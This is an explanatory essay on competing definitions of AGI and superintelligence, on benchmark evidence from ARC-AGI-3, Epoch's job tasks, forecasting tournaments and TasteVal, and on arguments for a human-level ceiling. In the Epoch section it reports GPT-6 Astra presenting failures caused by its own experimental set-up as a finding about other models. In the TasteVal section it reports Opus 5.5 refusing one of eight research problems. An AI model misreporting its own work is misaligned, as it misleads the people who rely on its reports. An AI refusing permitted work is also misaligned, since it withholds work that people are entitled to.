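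Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship and writes about using AI, takes a position in between. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. On 9 November he judged that Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" met this definition. He had asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. Fable studied the keyboard's two control apps to find out how its lights and joystick worked, then wrote six games on the first attempt. It also wrote a business plan that would have impressed him from a team of MBA students. He stopped the experiment before Fable could run the business, and doubted it could have done so without help.

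Mollick thinks the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. For example, Fable built him an accurate but joyless course website and didn't identify the problem until he complained. The objection about common sense was therefore stronger in March, when models still made mistakes that any adult would spot.

These definitions set very different standards:

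| Source | AGI is AI that... | Has AI met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sloan | does a wide range of tasks without special training for each | Yes, since 2020 |
| Chen and colleagues | has the breadth and depth of ability that people expect of each other | Yes, by early 2026 |
| Mollick | matches most experts at most intellectual work on a computer | Almost, in November 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Not in October 2025 |
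| Hassabis | has all the cognitive capabilities of people | Not yet |

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, concludes that people should stop using the term AGI. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single point from a distance but is spread out up close. When researchers began using the term in the early 2000s, AI was so far from every definition that their differences didn't matter. AI now meets some definitions and falls well short of others, so two people can agree that AGI is near and mean different things. She would rather people named the milestone they care about, such as AI that does all AI research by itself, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips.

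Toner still finds "superintelligence" useful because she thinks AI remains far enough from it for the word to point in a clear direction. Smith's essay is a problem for that view, because if people start using the word for existing AI, it will become as confusing as "AGI". One of Toner's readers thinks this has already begun.

### ARC-AGI-3 and learning from scratch

One important human ability is working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI benchmarks, launched a test of this in the same month as Smith's essay. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a set of small turn-based games that use no language and require no outside knowledge. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things.

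People could solve every game. Every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent at the launch, according to the news site The Decoder. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.37 per cent, GPT-5.4 0.26 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 0.25 per cent. These were the best models available when Smith made his argument.

The contrast is a little less extreme than it looks. The scoring compares the number of actions the AI takes with a human baseline and squares the result, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the marks for that level. A model can therefore finish a level and score almost nothing for it. The 100 per cent for people is also a collective result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that at least two people beat each game, and that the designers revised or dropped any that were too difficult. An ordinary person would not necessarily finish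 every game.

The models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 stayed very low for a while and then rose fast. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, reached 7.8 per cent. OpenAI then found that part of the problem was the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. The model had seemed unable to learn partly because it could not remember what it had just learned. When the company let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarise long sessions, its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

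ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on the test in September with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserved its reasoning. With the second harness, and at its highest reasoning setting, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. The baseline for each level was the median number of actions among the people who completed it, from a group of about 500 members of the public. Astra wrote down the rules of each game in a compact notation of its own and used them to plan its moves.

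This greatly surprised the test's makers, who had expected AI to keep needing more trial and error than people even after it could finish the games. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Measured by number of actions, Astra learned these games more efficiently than people did, but it was far more expensive. The 99.9 per cent run cost nearly $19,000, while the testers paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

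ARC Prize did not say that Astra was AGI. The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, which real life often lacks. Still, anyone who used the benchmark in March as evidence that AI lacked a basic human ability had to give up that argument within six months.

### Doing a real job

One of Smith's readers proposed a simpler test in reply to the physicist who used GPT-5.2 for research. The reader asked why a scientist with a superintelligent assistant would be working at all, when typing "go do my job" should be enough.

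Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried roughly this with its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, which Epoch published in October. Researchers gave six models 11 tasks, which covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research project design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

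The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean AI could do 65 per cent of the job. Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. On one task, Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them so little text that 22 per cent of the runs couldn't produce an answer. It then reported these failures, which its own set-up had caused, as an important finding about the models.

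In November Epoch tested a newer group of six models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, 17 points more than the best score in October, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, even though the two models had roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would. In the research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

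Epoch's study is limited to a few tasks at one organisation, and the people marking the work were judging possible replacements for themselves. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt, so the remaining tasks were partly selected for being difficult for AI. Epoch's employees are specialists, and most people couldn't meet their standard either, so the models' failure doesn't show that they are less capable than an ordinary person.

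It is more damaging to the claim of superintelligence, which requires comparison with the best people. Experts also do better than AI on other tests. The Remote Labor Index uses real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animations, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is as good as a paid professional's. A reader of Hong and colleagues pointed out that GPT-5, which had scored 57 per cent on the ten-ability test, succeeded on 1.7 per cent of these projects. The best agent at that time succeeded on 2.5 per cent. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, newer agents raised the record to 15.8 per cent.

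The same reader cited a stricter way of calculating the ten-ability score, which penalises uneven abilities and lowers GPT-5's result from 57 to about 24 per cent. A system that scores 100 on one ability and zero on another has an ordinary average of 50, but it cannot complete any job that needs both.

Experts are also still ahead in some games, where marking errors can't explain the gap. Slay the Spire is a strategy video game in which the player builds a deck of cards. Mantell and Stewart report that in October 2026 the best model won 20 per cent of its games at the hardest setting, while top human players win an estimated 85 per cent. Six months earlier, leading models had struggled to win even at the easiest setting, but the best now win more than 90 per cent of games at that level.

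### How much of the dispute is about words?

Smith and his critics agree that AI is jagged but disagree about whether a jagged system should count as superintelligent, and no experiment can settle that. Smith can use the word his own way because he explains what he means by it. But most people who discuss superintelligence use something close to Bostrom's definition, so many readers will take his title to mean much more than his essay argues. One reader who accepted the argument still called the choice of word "strategically risky", because people would argue about the label instead of what to do about the technology.

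Smith's claim that AI reasons as well as a person across most mental work is the part of his case that evidence can test. He overstated it in March, when models could barely play games that untrained people could work out for themselves and needed close supervision in research. By December his case would have been much stronger, although the best models still couldn't do an Epoch researcher's job unsupervised.

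Bostrom's definition requires AI to greatly exceed people in virtually every domain. If Smith is right that people already perform close to the best possible level in some important domains, no machine could meet that definition.

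## Why might AI never far surpass people at some tasks?

Smith briefly raises the ceiling conjecture, which is that AI may never get much better than people at most of the things people still did better than computers in 2021. He writes that he doesn't want to get sidetracked, and he gives the conjecture a "nonzero chance", which could mean 1 per cent or 60.

In the text that Asia Times republished, Smith suggests that people are so specialised in finding patterns in sparse data, combining them into intuition and judgement, and communicating them in language that they have come close to "the theoretical maximum". If he is right, AI could still match or even slightly surpass people at these tasks, but it couldn't get far ahead.

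Smith thinks this would explain why Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics but, Smith supposes, would sound like "a fairly smart normal dude" on where to get lunch or which films are best. Smith thinks it would also explain why chatbots didn't seem much more intelligent in conversation even though AI had become much better at mathematics, coding and forecasting over the previous year.

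Both have simpler explanations. Tao has spent his life practising mathematics and presumably hasn't practised choosing lunch. People also have no agreed way to judge a lunch recommendation, so a far better adviser would be hard to recognise. Ordinary conversation is a similarly weak test, because a superb doctor and a mediocre one might sound equally sensible about a common cold. The conjecture needs a reason for a limit near the human level, and other writers have proposed several.

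### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, the AI researcher who designed the original ARC-AGI puzzles, argued more broadly in a series of posts in March 2026 that people wrongly imagine intelligence as a quantity like height, which could increase without limit. He called it "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound" and compared improving it to making a ball rounder, which makes little difference once the ball is nearly a perfect sphere. Smith quoted the posts on Noahpinion in July.

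The ratio is between experience and skill. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) called for a definition of intelligence that allows comparisons between two systems and with people. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* (Towell) explains the definition behind the ball comparison, which is that an intelligent system needs little data before it can handle new situations. Suppose that a person needs ten examples to learn a game and the best possible learner needs eight. Even the most advanced AI could then learn the game with only two fewer examples than the person. But if the best possible learner needs one example, AI could learn the game from a tenth as many as the person needs.

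Chollet's comparison doesn't settle which of these is closer to the truth. Towell identifies the theoretical optimum as Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can fully carry it out, so nobody can measure exactly how far people fall short of it.

A later result suggests that ordinary people have room to improve. On most levels of ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra learned the games in fewer actions than the median person who completed them. This is some evidence against Chollet's view, but it doesn't refute it, because he was talking about smart people and conceded that even they aren't quite at the bound.

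Chollet accepted that machines would have other advantages, such as speed, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people could mostly get these from external tools. Towell replies that a notebook stores information but doesn't let anyone think about more of it at once. Someone can write down 500 variables, but still has to reason about a handful at a time, and may never notice a pattern that involves all of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from the interactions among many of its parts. People had worked on that problem for decades with supercomputers.

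AlphaFold is good evidence against the claim about tools but weaker evidence against the conversion ratio, because it learned from a large collection of protein structures that laboratories had already measured. It shows that a machine can find patterns people can't when data is plentiful, while Chollet's bound and Smith's conjecture are about learning from very little data.

Towell also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem gives problems with no pattern the same weight as all others, so it has little bearing on a world full of regularities. But Towell can still argue without it that human learning suits the problems our ancestors faced, such as keeping track of a small group of people, and may suit other problems badly.

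The disagreement dates back to at least 2017, when MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* responded to Chollet's essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a non-profit that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI.

### Irreducible error

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think many tasks limit how well anyone, human or AI, can do them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025, they argued that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, which people can keep under control, and that "superintelligence" as people usually conceive it is incoherent. They think AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter so much there. In many other areas, they expect a high irreducible error, the error that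 remains however good the predictor is, and believe people are already close to it.

Their essay predicts that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. For forecasting, they compare AI with trained people, particularly teams, who may use simple automated tools. This is a higher standard than Smith's, which is the most thoughtful individual.

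Forecasting shows how irreducible error works, because it has an exact score. A forecaster gives an event a probability f. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between f and the outcome, so lower is better. If the true probability is p, the expected score is:

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right, (f − p)², is the forecaster's error, which a better forecaster can reduce to zero. The second term, p(1 − p), doesn't contain f, so no forecast can reduce it.

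Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening. A forecaster who says 60 per cent has an expected score of 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.22. A perfect forecaster says 70 per cent and has an expected score of 0.21. The first forecaster is wrong by ten percentage points, but correcting that error improves the score by less than 5 per cent. If many important questions are like this, even an enormously intelligent AI would look only slightly better than a competent person.

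However, p depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 70 per cent of a large set of events happen, and someone who reads more can divide them into two equal groups, one in which 95 per cent happen and another in which 45 per cent do. The irreducible error is now the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, which is about 0.15.

| Forecast | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 50 per cent for every event | 0.25 |
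| 60 per cent for every event | 0.22 |
| 70 per cent for every event | 0.21 |
| 95 or 45 per cent, after more reading | about 0.15 |

The extra reading improves the score far more than perfecting the original forecast does. It also uses an advantage that Smith says AI already has, which is reading a huge amount very quickly. So the error may be irreducible for a person with a week to prepare but reducible for a machine that can read every relevant document. However, the extra documents have to contain useful information, and the formula doesn't show how often they do.

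The same reasoning applies to recommending lunch. An adviser who knew only that someone usually likes noodles would often be wrong. One with a record of every meal that person had enjoyed might do much better, but would probably still make some mistakes, because people's moods change and they don't always know what they want.

Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, thinks human forecasters may be near the limit of possible accuracy. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the study found that markets in which people bet on sports results and film takings beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6 per cent. Perhaps the models had already captured most of what anyone could predict.

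The reply on Astral Codex Ten is that sport is unusually hard to predict. Leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, because fewer people would watch a contest with an obvious winner. In the sports data, the markets' squared error was about 0.04 lower than that of a constant 50 per cent forecast. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where many of the questions are about geopolitics, professional forecasters' error was 0.13 lower. A constant 50 per cent forecast always scores 0.25, so the professionals must have scored about 0.12. AI could therefore reduce their error by at most about 0.12, and some of that error is surely irreducible.

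### What reasoning cannot supply

Clifford Sosin, the investor who thinks superintelligence has arrived, still believes it has a limit. In the passages Smith quoted, Sosin describes human knowledge as "a thin scatter of facts", with reasoning filling the space between them. He says reasoning works extremely well where that space is smooth and answers are easy to check, as in coding, mathematics and most administrative work. But he thinks most of what matters involves complex systems, where two known facts are little help in working out what lies between them. He argues that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps better but "doesn't produce new facts".

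If two drugs are equally plausible on all the existing evidence, only testing can show which one works. Sosin is right that intelligence can't replace such tests, but it does affect how many are needed. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible causes explains a fault in a machine. An engineer who checks them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average, while one who can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining causes will need only ten. Such efficient tests aren't always available, and a slow test takes the same time whoever designs it.

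Smith adds that chaos limits prediction even when data is plentiful. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow into huge errors in predicting the future, even though the system follows exact laws.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and someone builds instruments that make the initial error a thousand times smaller. After ten doublings, which take 20 days, the error will have grown by a factor of 1,024 and be about as large as the old forecast's initial error. The thousandfold improvement therefore adds about 20 days of useful prediction. Another thousandfold improvement, making a million in all, adds only about 20 more.

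Chaos is the best argument for diminishing returns, because neither clever reasoning nor extra computing power can remove it. But it doesn't place the limit near the human level. A computer model can forecast the weather much further ahead than an unaided person can, though the same chaos limits both. Chaos also doesn't rule out predicting averages. Anyone with the weather records can estimate how many wet days London will have next year, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day.

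Another way to deal with an unpredictable system is to correct it quickly when it deviates. One of Smith's readers on Noahpinion pointed out that engineers often control machines this way, with simple rules and without a deep understanding of the system. Another reader, who has a doctorate in control theory, replied that many common methods use an explicit model. With or without a model, a controller that can measure and correct more often doesn't need to predict as far ahead, which gives a fast machine an advantage.

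Another reader used computer science to make a similar argument for limited returns. Many practical planning and scheduling problems are NP-hard, which roughly means that no known method solves them exactly and stays fast as they grow. If every extra delivery on a route doubles the work, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only ten more deliveries. Others replied that some of these problems have good approximations, and that programs routinely solve very large examples of other NP-hard problems. The reader who raised the argument conceded that people might not be able to match the machine's solutions. The argument puts a limit on how much a superintelligence could gain from more computing power, but not on how far ahead of people it could be.

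### The case against a ceiling at human level

MIRI holds that skilled people are far below the highest possible level of ability. *The Problem*, its statement of the case against building superintelligence, says that soon after AI can do something, it "vastly outstrips" every human at it. An older website on the intelligence explosion makes the same claim in *plenty of room above us*, which calls the human level "a minor pit stop" on the way to the highest intelligence that physics allows.

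Go is the standard example of a task at which the best human play turned out to be far from the limit, even though professionals had studied the game for centuries. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned entirely by playing against itself and won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee.

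A critic in the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem* objected that AI did not rapidly overtake people at Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing or code once it could do them at all. Go programs had played at amateur level for years before AlphaGo, so the overtaking looks rapid only if "doing Go at all" means beating a leading professional. A defender accepted that the wording was exaggerated and proposed a weaker claim, that once AI can compete with human professionals at a task, people usually fall behind within a handful of years. The critic agreed that many people wrongly think superintelligence is impossible. The two disagreed about how long AI would stay near the human level, but neither thought it would stay there permanently.

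Go challenges the belief that human experts are perfect more directly than it challenges Smith. His conjecture is about what people did better than computers in 2021, and computers had won at Go by then. The game also has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice, unlike choosing a career or judging a film. But before AlphaGo, strong players often explained their moves as intuition, which is on Smith's list. Go shows that experts can have excellent intuition by human standards and still be far from the best possible play, and they may have no way of knowing this until a machine does better.

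When a computer first beat the world chess champion in 1997, a one-pawn handicap would have been enough to put people back ahead, according to Astral Codex Ten. The necessary handicap has since risen to about 2.4 pawns. By this rough measure, the best human players must be at least that far from perfect play.

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that irreducible error exists but sees no reason to put it at the human level. It argues that there is no single human level, because the best forecaster in a village will lose to the best in a city, who will lose to the best in the world. Better tools push performance higher still. Concluding that the current champion has reached the limit is like learning that the fastest human runs at 25 miles per hour and concluding that this is the speed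 of light.

The group makes the same argument from the history of forecasting. Someone writing in 1980 would have thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock then identified "superforecasters" who beat them, and teams and better ways of combining predictions later beat individual superforecasters. There is also no reason to expect humans to forecast perfectly, since evolution on the African savannah did not select for the best possible forecasting. This also weakens Smith's suggestion that people approached the maximum by specialising, because a specialist only has to be better than the competition.

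However, a history of broken records can't show how much room for improvement is left. Sprinters also keep breaking records, by smaller and smaller margins. It also wouldn't always be a coincidence for people to be at the limit of what's possible. Any careful adult can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even the most powerful AI imaginable could only draw against them. One sign of such a limit is that all the good players perform equally well. Forecasters don't yet perform equally well. Samotsvety, a team of exceptional forecasters, consistently beats ordinary professionals.

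The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that forecasting may not have much room left for improvement. Scott Alexander, who also contributed to the group's reply, tries to estimate how much on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He uses a scale on which professional forecasters score about 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then supposes that AI will improve on the best people by as much as various earlier advances improved on what came before, which puts the limit at 56, 65 or 85, depending on the advance.

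If a prediction market gave a 50 per cent chance to something that was going to happen, the best possible AI would do only modestly better, giving it 54, 56 or 62 per cent on average. Alexander warns that these figures rely on rough calculations, some done with AI's help, so they are better as an illustration than as a forecast. He puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70 per cent.

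Two other replies are more confident. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that there are "very real limits to prediction" but concludes that in practice they do little to limit what AI could do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI forecasters have only recently caught up with the best people, so it is too early to tell whether they will level off there.

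### One answer or a million

All of these arguments are for a ceiling on the quality of a single answer. Such a ceiling wouldn't limit how quickly AI can answer, how many subjects it can cover, or how many copies can work at once.

A million copies of a perfect forecaster would all give the event in the earlier example a 70 per cent chance, so their expected score would be the same as one copy's, 0.21. Copies of an imperfect model wouldn't necessarily correct one another either, since they tend to make the same mistakes. But a million copies could forecast a million different events, including those that nobody would pay a human expert to think about, and update every forecast each time new information arrived. The limit on the accuracy of each forecast would not change, but the system as a whole would do something no group of people could.

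In July Smith centred his argument on this distinction. He wrote that even if machines are never as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, they have advantages that don't depend on being smarter. Companies can run more AI by building more data centres, while the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI can also take in far more detail than a person and process it much faster.

Smith thinks breadth might even open up whole areas of knowledge. He uses the term "cloud laws" for regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but not too chaotic to use. He gives the example of language, which LLMs use fluently although linguists never reduced it to simple rules. If many such laws exist, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary computers could do nearly as well as AI. People have to divide a problem into pieces small enough to explain to each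 other, and they could miss a pattern spread across all the pieces. Smith admits that this is speculative.

A ceiling on judgement is therefore compatible with the combination argument, which relies mainly on speed, memory and breadth. The ceiling would still matter a great deal when the outcome depends on the quality of one decision, such as whether a government should go to war, because making a mediocre judgement faster doesn't improve it.

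### How Smith's view changed

In March Smith described a possible limit to AI's ability at a few kinds of work, and expected it to keep improving at mathematics. By July he was more impressed by AI in general. He wrote that people could still find mental tasks they were better at, but that these last advantages "tend to disappear almost as quickly as we can identify them".

That sentence is consistent with his longest defence of the ceiling, which appears in the same essay, even though it sounds like a retraction. People lose their advantage as soon as AI matches them, and the conjecture is about what happens afterwards. If people really are near the limit, AI should catch up and then stall.

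Smith had broadened his conjecture by July, though. In March it was about intuition, judgement and communication. In July he suggested that people might already have been reaching diminishing returns in "individual cognitive capacity" as a whole, only a few paragraphs after describing how AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. That success fits poorly with a general ceiling near human ability, so the narrower version from March is easier to defend.

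Smith cited his own passage to show that he had raised the possibility well before Chollet, but he misdated it to "a year earlier". *Superintelligence is already here, today* and Chollet's posts appeared within weeks of each other. The wrong date makes Smith's view look more settled than it was.

In his November essay on whether an intelligence explosion matters, Smith expected AI to be superhuman in most domains soon. That is compatible with a ceiling on AI's abilities if "superhuman" means slightly better than the best person, but much harder to reconcile with his March conjecture if he means a large lead, because the conjecture covered most of the things that people had done better than computers.

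## What does the evidence show about forecasting, taste, persuasion and writing?

By October 2026 a team of AI forecasters had matched a team of professionals, and Claude Opus 5.5 had outperformed 24 experts at choosing machine-learning experiments. The tie in forecasting doesn't show that human performance is the best possible, and the result on experiments suggests that it isn't. The evidence is less clear for film recommendations, persuasion and fiction, where a fair comparison is harder to design.

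### Forecasting

The best test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting is FutureEval, a series of tournaments on Metaculus in which ten professional forecasters and ten bots answer the same questions. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus chose the ten bots by their scores on questions the professionals weren't given, so a lucky run on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined each side's forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

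The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to the outcome that occurred. If the professionals gave that outcome 80 per cent and the bots gave it 72 per cent, the bots score 100 × ln(0.72 / 0.80), or about −10.5. A score of zero is a tie. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bots' average score in six tournaments. The last column below converts each average back into a ratio.

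| Tournament | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, as a share of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 89% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 91% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 84% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 82% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 99% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 99.7% |

In three of the first four tournaments, the professionals' lead was too large to attribute to chance. In both 2026 tournaments, it was small enough to be due to chance. If the two teams had been equally good in the summer, a gap at least as large as the one observed would have appeared about 94 per cent of the time. The best individual professionals still had an advantage, taking the top four places on a combined leaderboard, but professionals held only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

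ForecastBench, the other main test, covers far more AI systems but has a weaker human comparison. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. This was slightly earlier than the institute had projected. After tests in October 2025, its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that AI was 0.017 points behind on a squared-error score and extrapolated that it would catch up in November 2026. In a February survey cited in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

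An earlier claim of parity came from *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system that matched expert forecasters on ForecastBench questions. Those questions had already been settled, so a system that searches the web for evidence could come across the answers. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, found that none had been tested rigorously enough to rule out leaked answers or luck. ForecastBench's own leaderboard avoids leaks by asking about events that haven't happened yet.

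Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, rebutted the July announcement in *Not So Fast* (2026). The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its main objection is good. ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts that superforecasters made once, in July 2024, mostly working alone. Superforecasters normally update their forecasts and work in teams, which do better than individuals. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison gets less reliable with time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

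Good Judgment also doubts that the AI systems are really forecasting. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets, and forecasters see the market's price when they answer, so they can do fairly well by copying it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 entries with the market prices the forecasters had seen. It found that 442 did worse than the price alone, and none reliably did better after allowing for the number that might beat it by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest. One superforecaster wrote that the market's 36 per cent was "about right". Both therefore started from the same prices and improved on them slightly, if at all, so a tie between them is less informative than it looks.

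Good Judgment describes another comparison, in which the Financial Times tested an AI system against the market and superforecasters on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 per cent, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The superforecasters' result is impressive but is weak evidence of greater skill by itself, because a forecaster who said 92 per cent would have had a squared error of only 0.0064. It takes many such decisions to show whether a forecaster is more accurate or just more confident.

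Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still held in December 2026, but only narrowly, because AI had matched a team of professionals without meaningfully beating one. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, had given a 60 per cent chance that by the end of November AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people who worked without AI. FutureEval doesn't settle whether that happened, because the best human forecasters now use AI for their own research. AI might already outperform professionals who had to work without it.

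### Why a tie doesn't prove a ceiling

The bots' score on FutureEval rose from −20 to about −1 in less than a year, which made them roughly level with people in 2026. A tie doesn't show whether they have reached a ceiling, because bots that keep improving would also be level with people at some point before passing them. The score hardly changed between spring and summer, but two tournaments are too few to show whether progress has stopped.

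In spring 2026, more reasoning and better tools still improved AI forecasts, which suggests that AI had not reached a ceiling. Metaculus ran two versions of each of eight models, and the version that reasoned for longer won in all eight pairs. If the extra reasoning made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. Simple systems also fell further behind more elaborate ones. The best bot that used a single standard prompt came second out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026.

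The ten best bots scored too close together to separate, which looks more like a ceiling. But the leading bot makers who answered a survey all used recent OpenAI models, so the scores may have been close because the bots were similar.

Easy questions can also produce a tie. On half of ForecastBench's market questions, the market price was within five percentage points of 0 or 100, so the outcome looked nearly certain. If an event has a 3 per cent chance of happening, a forecast of 3 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.029, and a forecast of 6 per cent has one of 0.030. A test made up of such questions would barely distinguish a good forecaster from one who knew the exact probabilities.

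De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, argues that AI forecasters still have considerable room to improve, because some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they can't read some web pages that people can. De Neufville works with Preseen, a company that makes such forecasters, but had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

His explanation for the change is a problem for the ceiling conjecture. He now thinks subjective judgement matters less to forecasting than he once believed, because people often use it in place of analysis that would take too long. AI can do that analysis. It does research in half an hour that would take him a week, and for one question Preseen's agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. If he is right, AI could forecast better than people even if human judgement were as good as it can be, because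 AI relies on judgement less.

The forecasting data therefore show AI at about the level of the best people, with no ceiling yet.

### Choosing experiments

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and what the results mean. It is close to the intuition that Smith thinks people may have nearly perfected. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured one part of taste, the design and interpretation of experiments, on eight AI research problems, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts.

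Most tests of AI research mix taste with programming skill, so Jaffe and Sherburn split the work in two. A "Researcher", either a person or the model under test, described each experiment in words and decided what to try next. A "Coder" wrote the program, ran it and reported the results. The Coder was always the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, and wasn't told whether the Researcher was a person or a model. Every Researcher had the same problem, the same kind of chip, and the same limits of 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time. Only the choice of experiments and the interpretation of their results differed.

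The 24 experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to study the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, and none could use AI to design experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the models were compared with the best attempt.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared models and experts by how much computing they needed to reach the same score. If the best expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached with 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because the models did far better on some problems than on others. Opus 5.5 refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives almost the same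 result, 2.25. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

This test is more informative about ceilings than the forecasting tournaments, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems on which the best possible score was far above what experts achieve. On most of them, the only limit is how much information the data contain. The models' final scores, relative to the experts', had doubled about every 15 months since 2023, with no sign of levelling off. Any ceiling on this kind of judgement is above the level of these experts. But the best of two or three people is a modest standard, and the best researchers in the world might have done considerably better.

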